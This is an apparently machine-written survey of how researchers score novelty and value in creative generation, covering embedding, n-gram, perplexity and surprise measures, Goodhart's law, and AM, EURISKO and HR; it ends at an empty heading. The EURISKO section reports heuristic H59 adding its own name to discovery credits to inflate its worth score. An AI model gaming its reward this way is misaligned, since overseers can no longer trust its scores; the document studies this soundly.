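# Specifying Value in Open-Ended Generation: Measuring and Rewarding Novelty That Is Also Useful

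## What it means to specify valuable novelty

An output has valuable novelty if it is both new and worth having. Most definitions of creativity require both, and people who build programs that write, draw or propose hypotheses have long tried to express the combination as a score that a computer can calculate. With such a score, they could tell which of two outputs is better or train a program to produce better ones. The tasks are open-ended, such as writing a poem, designing a chair, or proposing a conjecture or research idea, so there is no set of correct answers to compare an output with.

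Nobody can write an answer key for a four-line poem about rain, as they could for an arithmetic test. Countless different poems would serve, and a poem that matched the key word for word would be unwelcome because it was a copy. A stock verse in which raindrops patter on the pane and the speaker longs for sun again scans and rhymes, but most readers have met it many times. Twenty words drawn at random from a dictionary would almost certainly form a new sequence, but a useless one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023) illustrates novelty without value with a meaningless string of letters, and cites Immanuel Kant's remark of 1790 that "there can be original nonsense". A workable score has to rank both the stock verse and the random words below a poem that is fresh and good, and it has to do so for poems that do not exist yet.

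### The standard definition and Boden's

In 2012 the psychologists Mark Runco and Garrett Jaeger summed up decades of usage in what their field calls the standard definition of creativity, which requires originality and effectiveness. Other writers call originality "novelty", and call effectiveness "value", "usefulness" or "appropriateness". The last three words differ in meaning. A stock verse is an appropriate response to a request for a poem, and useful to someone filling a greetings card, but few readers would value it as a poem. Value, the broadest of the three, is the worth of an output for some purpose or audience.

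Both halves of the definition, originality and effectiveness, depend on standards that it leaves open. Colin (2017), in *Analyzing Ambiguity in the Standard Definition of Creativity*, argues that originality needs a context (a group or a history to compare with) and effectiveness needs a norm. He contrasts Vincent van Gogh with Betty, a New Caledonian crow that built a tool to reach food. Betty had never made such a tool or seen another crow make one, and it worked, so she meets the definition relative to her own past and her own purpose. Critics judge Van Gogh's originality against the history of art and his effectiveness by the norms of today's connoisseurs. Runco and Jaeger acknowledged part of this gap when they wrote that the definition "does not say anything about who is to judge each" criterion. A programmer has to settle these questions before a program can apply the definition, although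 people discussing creativity can leave them open.

Margaret Boden, a philosopher and cognitive scientist whose work shaped much of the research on creative programs, added a condition. In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, she writes that creative ideas are "new, surprising, and valuable". She also distinguished two kinds of newness. An idea is P-creative (psychologically creative) if it is new to the person who has it, and H-creative (historically creative) if, as far as anyone knows, nobody has had it before. Her example is a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* and compares the healing power of sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. Shakespeare used the image first, so hers is not H-creative, but it would be odd to deny her any credit.

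*Creative Priming* (Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026) uses P-creativity for language models because historical novelty is almost impossible to verify outside a narrow set of problems such as open conjectures, whereas checking novelty to the model requires only a record of its earlier behaviour. This test is practical but weaker than Boden's. The girl gets credit for her image because she had not read *Macbeth*, but a language model trained on text that includes the play could reproduce the image and pass as novel if the image did not appear in its earlier outputs.

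Even when the sense of "new" is fixed, a novelty score can depend on how finely proposals are compared. *Measuring the Creativity of Frontier LLMs in Automated Research* (2026) reports separate scores for value and novelty when language models propose modifications in automated research. The share of proposals that were new to the model was between 0.84 and 0.96 when the comparison looked for exact repeats of a modification, but only between 0.22 and 0.48 at the coarser level of variables. Value, which was scored from the record of whether each modification was kept or discarded, hardly differed between models (0.22 to 0.28).

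### Why researchers wanted a score

Computational creativity is the study and building of programs whose behaviour unbiased observers would call creative. Its best-known products include AARON, a drawing program that Harold Cohen began developing in the late 1960s, and JAPE, which generates punning riddles ("What kind of murderer has fibre? A cereal killer."). Here, a generator is any program that produces the outputs being judged, from rule systems like these to modern language models.

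A program can use a score to evaluate its own output as it generates. Boden (2009), in *Computer Models of Creativity*, observes that a computer can combine familiar ideas in new ways "until kingdom come"; the hard part is to generate and prune the combinations so that many of them are interesting. Programs therefore tend to generate candidates, evaluate them, keep the better ones, vary those and repeat. In the evolutionary art programs that Boden describes, a person picks the most pleasing image in each generation, because nobody has managed to state aesthetic values clearly enough for the program to apply them. A program for locating leaks in oil pipelines could apply its own criteria, since engineers can say what they want from it. A score for poems would have to do what the person does in the art programs, using criteria much less clear than the engineers'.

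Researchers also need scores to compare programs. Lamb, Brown and Clarke (2018), in *Evaluating Computational Creativity*, found no consensus on how to evaluate a creative system and doubted the reliability and validity of many of the existing methods. They cite a case in which the FACE framework ranked musical improvisation programs in the opposite order to other evaluation methods. A developer could hardly use such conflicting rankings to decide which program to improve.

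The remaining use of a score is to support the claim that a program is creative, which raises the question of what is being scored. Jordanous, in *Four PPPPerspectives on Computational Creativity*, lists four candidates: the product, the process behind it, the person (or program) responsible, and the "press", meaning the surrounding culture that influences and receives the work. Graeme Ritchie, who wrote formal criteria for judging a program by its output, argued at first that process is unimportant, since people ordinarily judge one another's creativity by what they make. Simon Colton replied with the example of two near-identical paintings of dots, one with the dots placed at random and the other with positions that represent the artist's friendships. Colton expects buyers to prefer the second. Jordanous wonders whether that shows a difference in creativity or only in appeal, which seems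 a fair doubt. Most scores for generators apply to products, because output is what a program can most easily measure.

### The five parts of a specification

Anyone who wants to turn valuable novelty into a working score has to supply five things:

1. A measure of novelty, which gives the difference between an output and a reference set, the stated collection of earlier things. Without a reference set the word "novel" has no definite meaning.
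2. A measure of value for some purpose or audience.
3. A rule that combines the two, by adding them, multiplying them, or setting a minimum for one and ranking by the other.
4. A judge whose opinion sets the standard. This could be a panel of poets, the general public, or a language model that stands in for them.
5. A search or training procedure that uses the score, either to select outputs or to change the generator.

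The system of Albalak and colleagues has all five. To measure novelty they use an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings point in similar directions. An output's deviation, Dev, is its average distance from a set of reference responses to the same prompt. For value they use a reward model, a model trained on human preferences to supply a number for how good a response is. The combining rule is multiplication:

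$$c = \text{Dev} \cdot \sigma\!\left(\frac{q - T}{\tau}\right)$$

Here $q$ is the reward model's score and $T$ is a threshold. The function $\sigma$ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1, which is one half at the threshold, and $\tau$ sets how sharply that value rises there. Invented figures for the rain poems show the effect. The random words might have a deviation of 0.9 and a rescaled quality of 0.02, for a product of 0.018. The stock verse, at 0.1 and 0.9, gets 0.09. A fresh and decent poem, at 0.5 and 0.8, gets 0.40.

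The reward is the number that training or selection tries to increase. In this system, it is the average of $c$ over a group of responses, multiplied by other terms, including the variety of the responses. Training changes a separate model that writes a short "primer" to guide the model that answers the prompt, while the answering model stays fixed. The reward model acts as the judge, so the standard comes from whoever supplied the preferences used to train it. That source is easy to overlook because no person appears in the formula.

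A specification can also keep several ratings separate instead of combining them into a single number. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), people and a language model rate texts on 11 separate dimensions, including novelty and value, and overall creativity has its own rating. Separate ratings work well for describing outputs, but most training procedures need one number or at least a ranking, so someone still has to choose a rule for combining the ratings.

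### Proxies and Goodhart's law

Embedding distances and reward model outputs are proxies, measurable scores that stand in for what readers of poems care about. Reward hacking means raising the reward without achieving what it was meant to stand for. For example, if rare words earned a poem a higher novelty score, a generator trained on that score might fill its poems with obscure botanical terms, which would raise the reward but make the poems worse.

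The general form of the problem is called Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, a British economist who wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems in the theory of artificial agents, summarises four mechanisms behind it. The mildest, regressional Goodhart, requires only an imperfect correlation between the measure and the goal. A basketball team that drafts players on height alone will get some tall players who play badly. In extremal Goodhart, optimisation pushes outputs beyond the range in which the correlation held. Readers may prefer an unusual metaphor to a common one, but they won't necessarily like the most unusual metaphor best.

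Causal Goodhart occurs when the proxy correlates with the goal but doesn't cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a hypothetical example in which longer answers tend to be better only because informative answers tend to be long. A reward model could learn to use length as a sign of quality, and selecting answers by its scores would then yield longer answers that are no better. Adversarial Goodhart involves actively manipulating the proxy, as when a generator exploits a known weakness of its judge.

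How much harm optimisation does depends on the errors in the proxy. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study how the correlation between a measure and the true goal changes as optimisation raises the measure. Pushing the measure too far is merely useless for the goal under what they call the weak law, but harmful under the strong law. They prove that which law holds depends on the tail of the distribution of the discrepancy between measure and goal, meaning how often very large errors occur. If such errors are common, most of the highest-scoring outputs will score that high because of an error. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the earlier assumption that goal and error are independent. They find that when extreme values of both are rare, dependence does not change the nature of the effect.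 They also construct an example in which only the error has a heavy tail and over-optimisation occurs.

People can train a reward model only on preferences about outputs that already exist, and most of those are ordinary. A reward for novelty pushes the generator towards outputs unlike the training examples, where the model's estimates of value are probably least accurate.

### Mismatch and drift

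A proxy can diverge from human judgment in two ways. Mismatch is a difference that exists before any optimisation. Drift is a difference that develops over time, either because a generator optimises its outputs for the proxy or because people's standards change.

The Divergent Association Task is a clear case of mismatch. It asks for ten nouns that are as different from one another as possible, and the score is the average distance in meaning between the first seven valid ones. People's scores correlate with their scores on older creativity tests. *Beyond Divergent Creativity* (Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle, 2026) gave the task to a range of language models and compared their answers with 500 lists of nouns drawn at random from the electronic dictionary WordNet. No model family beat the random lists at any setting tested. The test presumably works for people because they do not pick nouns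 at random from a dictionary. When a program does, scoring by distance alone gives top marks to the equivalent of the random rain poem.

Nakajima and colleagues also explicitly told the models to maximise the test score, and the score rose for most model families. This is a small example of what happens when a generator optimises for the measure. To establish drift, though, we would also need people to rate the lists produced under both instructions, to see whether the words became less valuable as the score rose.

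Optimising against the hypothetical reward model that favours length would produce drift. Its scores might agree quite well with people's on ordinary answers, and the disagreement would grow only as selection favoured longer and longer ones. Novelty adds another complication, which Albalak and colleagues call the creative paradox. Training on a creative success makes it more likely to recur, but it is no longer new when it does. If the reference set never changes, the hundredth copy of a striking rain poem still gets the full novelty score, even though its readers have long since tired of it.

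Changing standards can cause drift even without optimisation. Boden asks who would now proudly admit to having worn a beehive hairdo in the 1960s. Van Gogh sold a single painting in his lifetime. Colin quotes Marcel Proust on how the public at first refused to accept Renoir's pictures as pictures of women, then learned from them to see the women in the street as Renoirs. In cases like this, the work changes the standard people judge it by, and a reward model trained on preferences at the time would have given it a low score. Such reversals are one reason the psychologist Robert Weisberg would drop value from the definition of creativity.

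Mismatch and drift require different evidence. A researcher can find mismatch by correlating the score with people's ratings on a fixed batch of outputs, and much of the evidence on creativity scores is of this kind. Finding drift requires repeating the comparison after the generator has trained against the score, or collecting new ratings of the same outputs years later. Good agreement on the fixed batch is only limited evidence that the later comparison will also show agreement. If El-Mhamdi and Hoang are right that rare, very large errors determine how badly optimisation goes, a sample of a few hundred typical poems may contain none of the errors that matter.

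## Measuring novelty

The novelty measure looks the easiest of the five parts of a specification to supply, because a program can compare an output with earlier things without anyone judging whether the output is good. The main measures compare meanings, compare word sequences, calculate how improbable a text is under a model, or calculate how much it changes an observer's beliefs.

Improbability and belief change strictly measure surprise rather than novelty. Barto, Mirolli and Baldassarre (2013), in *Novelty or Surprise?*, explain that novelty comes from comparing a thing with memory, and surprise from comparing it with an expectation. A line from *Macbeth* in a dishwasher manual would surprise a reader who knows the play by heart, even though the line is not new to them. People still use improbability and belief change as novelty scores, and the reference set still matters because expectations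 come from what the model or observer has seen before.

### Distance from the reference set

A distance measure takes an output, a reference set and some way of describing both in numbers. For recipes, the numbers might be quantities of ingredients and cooking times. For text they usually come from an embedding model, and the distance between an output $g$ and a reference text $c$ is one minus the cosine of the angle between their embeddings:

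$$\text{Novelty}(g,c) = 1 - \cos(\mathbf{e}_g, \mathbf{e}_c)$$

Two texts score 0 if their embeddings point the same way and 1 if their embeddings are at right angles. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) applies this formula to hypotheses written by language models, comparing each one with the background text the model received. A hypothesis could score well and still be well known in its field, since the comparison excludes the field's literature. *QUIET* (2026), a benchmark in which models fill gaps in stories, measures the distance from the consensus answer, so a high score means the model wrote something most others would not.

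Measuring novelty against many reference texts also requires a rule for combining the distances. Suppose a program copies one poem from a set of ten, and the other nine are all at a distance of 0.6 from it. The average distance is still 0.54, even though the distance to the nearest poem is 0. An average, like the deviation term of Albalak and colleagues, measures how much an output differs from the set as a whole, so detecting the copy requires the nearest distance.

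### Rare word sequences

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words. The simplest n-gram measures count how many of an output's n-grams are missing from the reference set. *AI as Humanity's Salieri* (Lu, Sclar and colleagues, 2024) introduces the best-known elaborate version, the Creativity Index, to estimate how much of a text someone could assemble from snippets already on the web.

The index starts from a quantity called L-uniqueness. For a text $x$ and a reference corpus $C$, a program looks for every run of at least $L$ words in $x$ that also occurs in $C$. The L-uniqueness, $\text{uniq}(x,L)$, is the share of words in $x$ that fall inside no such run. The Creativity Index adds up these shares over a range of lengths:

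$$\text{Creativity Index}(x) = \sum_{n \geq L} \text{uniq}(x,n)$$

In practice the range of lengths needs an upper limit. *CreativityPrism* (2025), a benchmark that includes the index, sums over lengths 5 to 12 and divides by eight, so the result falls between 0 and 1.

A small example shows how nonsense can rank highest. The corpus $C$ contains two lines, "the rain is falling on the window pane" and "I listen to the rain on the roof at night". Of the three candidate lines below, the third is the second candidate with its words shuffled. The middle column shows the effect of adding a third line to $C$, "she knew every roof by heart".

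| Candidate | L = 3 | L = 3, larger corpus | L = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the rain is falling on the roof | 0 | 0 | 0.14 |
| the rain is learning the roof by heart | 0.63 | 0.25 | 1 |
| heart roof the by learning rain is the | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At L = 3, "the rain is" matches the corpus, so three of the fresh line's eight words count as unoriginal and it scores 5/8. The shuffled line is nonsense, but it contains no matching run and gets the maximum score. Adding one line to the corpus lowers the fresh line's score to 2/8, because "roof by heart" now also matches, but doesn't change the shuffled line's score. At L = 4, the measure gives both lines the same score.

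The real index compares text with RedPajama, a collection of 900 million web documents. Counting only exact matches, Lu, Sclar and colleagues found that professional human writing scored 66.2% higher on average than text from language models, with the smallest gap in poetry (31.1%) and the largest in speeches (115.3%). Training on human preferences lowered the models' index by 30.1%. When near-paraphrases also counted as matches, it fell by only 8.9%, so most of the loss seems to have been in wording. Telling ChatGPT to "be bold and creative" made no significant difference.

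The choice of corpus can determine a text's novelty score. Any work that is itself in the corpus scores zero, so the researchers had to remove copies and quotations of each human text they tested. GPT-4's score could instead be too high, because RedPajama ends two years before GPT-4's training data does, and a phrase that GPT-4 took from a newer page would pass as original. The researchers therefore used text generated by three newer open models for the comparison, and found human novel-writing 30.3% more original than GPT-4's. That is a reasonable workaround, but it measures how much a text differs from what other language models write, which gives human writers an obvious advantage.

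### Improbability under a model

A language model gives each word a probability based on the words before it. Surprisal is the negative logarithm of that probability, and perplexity summarises it over a text of $N$ words:

$$\text{PPL}(x) = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{N} P(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right)^{-1/N}$$

Perplexity is 4 if the model gives every word a probability of one in four, and 1,000 if it gives every word a probability of one in a thousand. Computing it requires only the text and the model. The reference set is the model's training data, which the person using the score often cannot inspect, and choosing a different model changes the reference set.

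Surprisal partly tracks human judgments of novelty. *Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty Judgments* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.42 between GPT-2's surprisal at 15,155 metaphorical words and human ratings of how novel the metaphors were. With the largest version of GPT-2, the correlation was 0.37. Larger models usually predict text better, so better prediction did not improve the measure here. For whole ideas, *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* found little or no correlation between a metric based on mean perplexity and human judgments of novelty. One likely reason is that surprisal responds to rare words whether or not they express anything new. *QUIET* gives this weakness as its reason for preferring embedding distance.

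### Bayesian surprise

Itti and Baldi (2005), in *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention*, define surprise by its effect on an observer. The observer starts with beliefs about which model $M$ of the world is right, expressed as a prior distribution $P(M)$. After seeing data $D$, the observer updates these by Bayes' theorem to a posterior, $P(M \mid D)$. Surprise is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another:

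$$S(D,\mathcal{M}) = \int_{\mathcal{M}} P(M \mid D)\,\log \frac{P(M \mid D)}{P(M)}\,dM$$

Suppose a reader opens an anthology without knowing whether it collects rhymed or free verse, and gives each a probability of one half. The first poem is nine times as likely in a free-verse anthology, so the reader now gives free verse a probability of 0.9, and the Bayesian surprise is 0.53 bits. If the first page instead holds a string of characters with a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in either kind of anthology, its surprisal is about 20 bits, but its Bayesian surprise is zero because the reader's belief doesn't change. Itti and Baldi use a similar case to argue that looking for outliers can be misleading.

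They tested the idea by tracking the eye movements of eight people watching video clips. Of the viewers' gaze shifts, 72% went to places with above-average surprise. The share rose to 84% for places that all four viewers of a clip had looked at. The program computed surprise from low-level features such as colour and motion in small patches of the image, so the experiment supports the measure as an account of attention but does not show whether it would identify an original poem.

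To apply the formula to poems, someone would have to write down an observer's hypotheses about poetry and the prior probability of each. The observer's history then serves as the reference set. *Mutual Information Surprise* (2025) points out that each new observation shifts beliefs less as data accumulate, so the measure can overlook rare but meaningful events. A simulated reader that has read a million poems might barely update its beliefs after reading an original one.

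### The noise problem

Random output scores very well on most of these measures. Shuffled words form n-grams that nobody has written and sequences to which language models assign low probability, and they tend to be far from ordinary text in meaning. For example, random noun lists beat every model family on the Divergent Association Task. This weakness matters more when a program uses novelty as its search objective, because noise is much easier to produce than good poems.

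Bayesian surprise only partly avoids counting noise as novel. Itti and Baldi note that a shower of randomly coloured pixels soon stops being surprising, because after a few moments it teaches the observer nothing. But it can be very surprising when it first appears, as *Salience and Attention in Surprisal-Based Accounts of Language Processing* observes of static on a television screen. Similarly, a reader who opens an anthology expecting poems and finds a page of gibberish may sharply revise their view of the book.

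*Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008) proposed rewarding learning instead. An observer stores everything it has seen in compressed form and keeps trying to improve the compression. Whenever it finds a regularity that lets it store the same history in fewer bits, it receives a reward proportional to the number of bits saved. It gets no reward for sitting in the dark, because that history already compresses to almost nothing, or for watching white noise, because noise can't be compressed. The interesting material has a pattern that the observer has not yet found but can find.

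In a hypothetical example, a stock verse might take 100 bits to store both before and after study, so its reward would be 0. Random words might take 1,000 bits both times and also earn 0. A poem that seems shapeless until the reader notices that each line answers an earlier one might go from 1,000 bits to 600 and earn 400. A second encounter would earn little because the reader has already learned the pattern.

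In 1990 Schmidhuber rewarded an agent in proportion to its predictor's errors, assuming that large errors would lead to learning. By 1991 he had recognised that such an agent would concentrate on the parts of its environment where noise kept the errors high, so he switched to rewarding improvements in the predictor.

In principle, compression progress handles the noise problem best of these measures, but it is hard to use because the observer has to learn from each output and then check how well it compresses its whole history. Schmidhuber lists doing this accurately and efficiently as future work. The score also depends on what the observer can learn. The digits of π look random to a statistical learner, although a very short program generates them. Schmidhuber suggests that twelve-tone music appeals more to people with some training in it for a similar reason. An original work whose structure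 is too difficult for the observer to learn therefore gets the same score as noise.

It also leaves out value for a purpose. Schmidhuber deliberately separates interest from external rewards such as the pleasure of a hot bath. A poem in which every seventh word is "turnip" would earn a reward because it contains a pattern that is new to most readers and easy to learn.

Grace and Maher (2015), in *Specific curiosity as a cause and consequence of transformational creativity*, ask whether an output violates a confident prediction. Their framework gives each possible artefact two numbers, its predicted likelihood and the system's confidence in that prediction. If the likelihood is low and the confidence is high, the artefact is unexpected. If both are low, it is inexplicable, and the system should learn more before drawing conclusions. They imagine a recipe program that has processed very few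 recipes when it is given its first slow-cooked dish. It rates an eight-hour cooking time as unlikely, but with low confidence, so the dish is inexplicable. After processing many Western recipes, it predicts with high confidence that ginger will appear with butter and sugar, so a recipe for ginger-and-soy chicken is unexpected.

Confidence guards against mistaking ignorance for novelty, which none of the simpler scores do, but it does not remove noise. A program with extensive data on cooking would assign very high confidence to the expectation that nobody makes custard with gravel, so it would classify a recipe for gravel custard as unexpected. Grace and Maher accept that an artefact that is only novel is "merely weird" and rely on a separate evaluation, which in the recipe example comes from users' ratings.

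### N-gram novelty against expert judgment

The most detailed test of an n-gram measure against human readers is *Death of the Novel(ty)* by Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025). They took 50 passages of about 400 words from *New Yorker* fiction and had two open models, OLMo and the larger OLMo-2, write 25 passages each from one-sentence summaries of the originals. They split the passages into short expressions and asked 26 professional writers whether each selected expression made sense by itself, made sense in context, and was novel. An expression counted as creative only if the same writer answered yes to all three. Including a small follow-up on two commercial models, the study collected 8,618 annotations of 2,783 expressions.

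They measured n-gram novelty as a perplexity based on counts. For each word, a program finds the longest run of preceding words that occurs in the model's training corpus, then calculates how often the word follows that run. This required open models, whose training corpora, of 2.6 and 4.2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), are public.

The measure did predict creativity. An increase of one standard deviation in log perplexity nearly doubled the odds that a writer would judge an expression creative (odds ratio 1.96). Yet writers judged expressions in the top quarter for n-gram novelty not creative about 91% of the time. And about a quarter of the distinct expressions judged creative had below-average perplexity. One of these, "Even when you're here, you're not here", uses very common words, but one writer praised it for showing the narrator's emotional disconnection.

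The 91% figure sounds worse than it is because the writers marked only about 7% of the selected expressions as novel. Even a fairly good measure would mostly pick out expressions they did not consider creative. The odds ratio is a better guide to whether n-gram novelty carries any signal, and it shows that it does. The 91% figure shows what would happen if someone used the measure as a filter, which is closer to how it would be used in a reward.

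In the *New Yorker* passages, rarer wording had no detectable effect on whether an expression made sense in context. In the open models' passages, expressions with rarer wording were less likely to make sense. One standard deviation more n-gram novelty cut the odds by about 16% for OLMo and 38% for the larger OLMo-2. Presumably, professional writers use unusual phrases for a reason and the models often did not. If so, a score that looks harmless on human prose could become harmful once a generator is optimized for it.

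The follow-up covered five passages each from GPT-5 and Claude 4.1. The odds of an expression counting as creative were about half as high for these models as for humans. Rarer wording again seemed to fit the context less well, as in a GPT-5 passage where someone whispers blessings "in a whisper that embarrassed the chairs". This effect was not statistically significant, but it would have been difficult to detect with ten passages and no access to the training data.

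The Creativity Index did somewhat better on whole passages. Expert writers compared imitations of famous authors by trained writers and by language models, and were more likely to prefer those with a higher index (odds ratio 1.66).

### Disagreement between measures

If these scores measured a single property, they would tend to agree. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation*, tested several of them in three domains, each with one set of texts labelled creative and another labelled uncreative. The film plots were written by people or by language models. The practical problems had unconventional or conventional solutions using household objects. The research ideas were introductions to papers that a machine-learning conference had accepted or rejected, matched on reviewers' scores for soundness and presentation. The table lists the set labelled creative first. Its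 last column gives the share of texts that contain at least one common grammatical pattern, so a lower figure should mean more originality.

| Domain | Creativity Index | Perplexity | Common pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film plots | 0.72 / 0.53 | 7.03 / 7.36 | 77.3% / 96.7% |
| Problem-solving | 0.76 / 0.75 | 13.98 / 14.11 | 38.7% / 31.9% |
| Research ideas | 0.71 / 0.71 | 8.62 / 8.50 | 54.6% / 63.2% |

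The Creativity Index separates the film plots clearly but is of no use in the other two domains. Perplexity barely separates anything, and the small difference it finds for plots favours the machine. The grammatical measure ranks the conventional solutions as more original. An inventive use for a coat hanger can be described in ordinary sentences, so measures of wording have little to detect.

Even the one success depends on the settings. With sequences of exactly five words and a sample of the Dolma corpus as reference, human plots scored 0.48 and machine plots 0.26. Averaging over lengths of 5 to 11 words narrowed the gap, with human plots scoring 0.87 and machine plots 0.78. Using part of another corpus, the Pile, as reference raised the five-word score of the same machine plots from 0.26 to 0.47. The researchers also scored the same film plots as retold on three websites, and the mean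 index ranged from 0.65 to 0.72, although a measure of a plot's originality should not depend on who summarised it.

They tried to measure ideas directly by having a language model extract five core concepts from each text and averaging the distances between their embeddings. This did not reliably separate the sets either, and rejected papers scored slightly higher than accepted ones (0.435 against 0.420). The method compares a text's concepts only with one another, not with a reference set, so a clichéd pairing such as rain and heartbreak could score well.

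Some of the failures may be due to poor labels. Conference acceptance is a noisy sign of creativity, and annotators shown random pairs from the three datasets agreed with the labels only 73% of the time. The plot labels are more reliable, since people preferred the human plot in 88 of 100 pairs, but there the index may be detecting machine authorship. Poor labels also cannot explain why a score changes when only the corpus or the wording changes. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* likewise found mostly weak correlations between seven automatic metrics and readers' ratings of short stories.

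### What a novelty score can establish

A good n-gram score is evidence that a text does not copy word sequences of a particular length from a particular corpus. This is useful to publishers worried about plagiarism and to anyone checking whether a model is reciting its training data. The evidence is incomplete, because a developer's private training data will be missing from any public corpus. A match also doesn't prove that the model memorised a particular document, since a common phrase may appear in thousands of them.

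Embedding distance extends the check from wording to meaning, but it is less precise. Neither kind of score can show that an idea is new to the world, because no reference set contains everything people have thought of. Nor can either show that an unfamiliar output is worth having. The scores are most defensible as a minimum requirement that rejects outputs too close to the reference set and gives no extra credit for greater distance. Once a poem has passed, more distance is at best weak evidence that it is better, and in the open models' fiction, phrases with rarer wording more often made no sense in context.

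## Writing down what counts as valuable

Some designers have specified value with hand-written rules, formulas, or predictions learned from people's ratings. Others have human evaluators judge it and give them a framework for doing so.

### Rules for interesting mathematics

*AM* (Lenat, 1976) describes a program of the same name that proposes new mathematical concepts and conjectures. It starts with 115 simple concepts from set theory, such as equality and deletion, and about 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb. Each concept is a record with 25 slots, one of which holds its worth. Some heuristics estimate that worth, and others use it to prioritize a list of tasks, such as finding examples of a concept. AM always carries out the task with the highest priority. It discards uninteresting results and gives each very interesting one a full record, which leads to further tasks.

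Under one rule, if a function's outputs can be ordered, the inputs with extreme outputs form an interesting set. When the function lists a number's divisors and the lists are ordered by length, this rule picks out the numbers with as few divisors as possible, which are the primes. AM also proposed studying numbers with unusually many divisors. Under another rule, if ten times as many things fail a test as pass it, a looser test may be more interesting. AM found so few examples of equal sets that it loosened equality to "has the same length as", a first step towards numbers. Both rules record what has tended to be worth pursuing in mathematics, and neither refers to primes or counting.

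*Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics* (Lenat, 1977) reports that AM rediscovered hundreds of common concepts and theorems in an hour, including arithmetic and the unique factorisation of numbers into primes. AM could only conjecture the theorems, because it had no concept of proof. It found no previously unknown mathematics on its own.

AM's results got worse as it moved further from its starting concepts. *Overview* (1976), the opening chapter of the thesis, attributes this to a reliance on hindsight. AM had to estimate a concept's value before developing it, but that value often becomes clear only afterwards. The chapter compares AM's evaluation to a relief map in which known mathematics forms mountain ranges above plains of trivia. If the heuristics come from analysing past discoveries, they are presumably most reliable in areas mathematicians have already explored.

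Seven years later, in *EURISKO*, Lenat (1983) offered another explanation for AM's success, one that gives the value rules less credit. AM defined each concept by a short LISP program and made new concepts by editing those programs. For example, changing "set" to "list" in the definition of a set of sets gives another sensible concept. Simple mathematical ideas tend to have short LISP definitions, so small edits often led from one useful idea to another. The edits worked less well as the definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page. Lenat writes that this makes it look "much more like a fluke that AM worked".

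A program can therefore produce a lot of good output because of how it generates candidates, even if its measure of value is weak. Lenat's thesis reports that AM withstood many kinds of "de-tuning". He took this as a sign of robustness, but it could also mean that the worth scores mattered little. Ritchie and Hanna's (1984) critique used AM to illustrate how researchers more widely were building impressive-looking programs without always stating their theoretical content clearly. They found AM's techniques somewhat obscure despite its performance. This seriously hinders anyone who wants to reuse AM's standard of interest, because nobody can tell which rules contributed to a good result without knowing exactly what each one did.

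### EURISKO's loopholes

Lenat's next program, EURISKO, could create and modify heuristics as well as concepts, so it had to score the worth of both, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. For a war game, the program kept one score for how useful a weapon was on a ship and another for how useful the weapon's record had been to EURISKO. Energy guns started at 500 on both. The first score fell to 100 because simulated battles showed that ships could carry enough armour to make the guns harmless. The second fell to 400 after EURISKO spent time looking for analogies between energy guns and other weapons, with little result.

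One of the first heuristics that EURISKO created, H59, quickly reached a worth of 999. Lenat could not see why until he monitored it closely and found that whenever the program made a new conjecture with high worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. EURISKO used this list as a proxy for which heuristics had contributed to a discovery, but any heuristic could edit it. Adding a safeguard was difficult because the heuristics had full access to EURISKO's code and could have changed the safeguard too. Lenat eventually put a small part of the code where the rest of the system could not modify it. H59 is an early example of reward hacking, which also occurs when people train language models on a score.

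Whether exploiting a loophole counts as a failure depends on the purpose. In the war game Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron, each player had a trillion credits to design a fleet under more than 100 pages of rules. EURISKO evaluated its designs by simulating battles between them. Most human entrants in the 1981 national tournament brought about 20 large ships. EURISKO won with a fleet of 96, most of them slow, heavily armoured and carrying many small weapons. The organisers changed the rules for 1982, and EURISKO won again with a very different fleet.

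EURISKO's designs exploited oddities in the rules. A hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave each one 101. The first hit then left 100, which was still enough. Lenat accepts that the program found loopholes rather than naval insights, and sees nothing wrong with that because his goal was to win the tournament. Victory in simulated battles was an excellent measure of value for that goal, but it would have been a poor one for a navy choosing real ships.

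Lenat also supplemented the score with his own judgment. After about every 12 hours of machine time, he went through the results, removing heuristics he considered invalid and rewarding those he understood and liked. He credited himself with about 60% of the win and EURISKO with about 40%.

In mathematics, EURISKO considered about 1,000 new concepts in 500 hours and rated 200 of them as interesting. Lenat says that people later inspected those 200 and agreed. He reports no such check on the other 800, so we can't tell how many good concepts the program undervalued. Dorin and Korb (2009) write in *Improbable Creativity* that both AM and EURISKO produced some interesting early results but soon degenerated into triviality.

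### Theorems as evidence of interest

*Automatic Concept Formation in Pure Mathematics* (1999), by Colton and colleagues, describes HR, a later mathematical discovery program that can build theories from just the axioms of finite algebras. HR forms concepts and conjectures, then uses two other programs to try to prove or disprove the conjectures. It estimates how interesting each concept is by measuring the concept's properties and assessing the theorems and proofs that involve it. It uses these estimates to choose the most promising concept to develop next, an approach called best-first search.

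Unlike AM, HR can support its statements with proofs, but a true statement can be dull. "Every number equals itself" is a theorem, and a program that gave credit for theorems regardless of their content could produce endless others like it. Giving more credit for theorems that are hard to prove might be better, although some hard proofs are only tedious. The best evidence that HR's output interests people comes from Colton and Wiggins (2012), who report in *Computational Creativity* that theorems from HR have appeared in the mathematical literature. This shows that some of its results were worth publishing, but not how often its estimates of interest matched mathematicians' own.

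### Formulas and ratings for images

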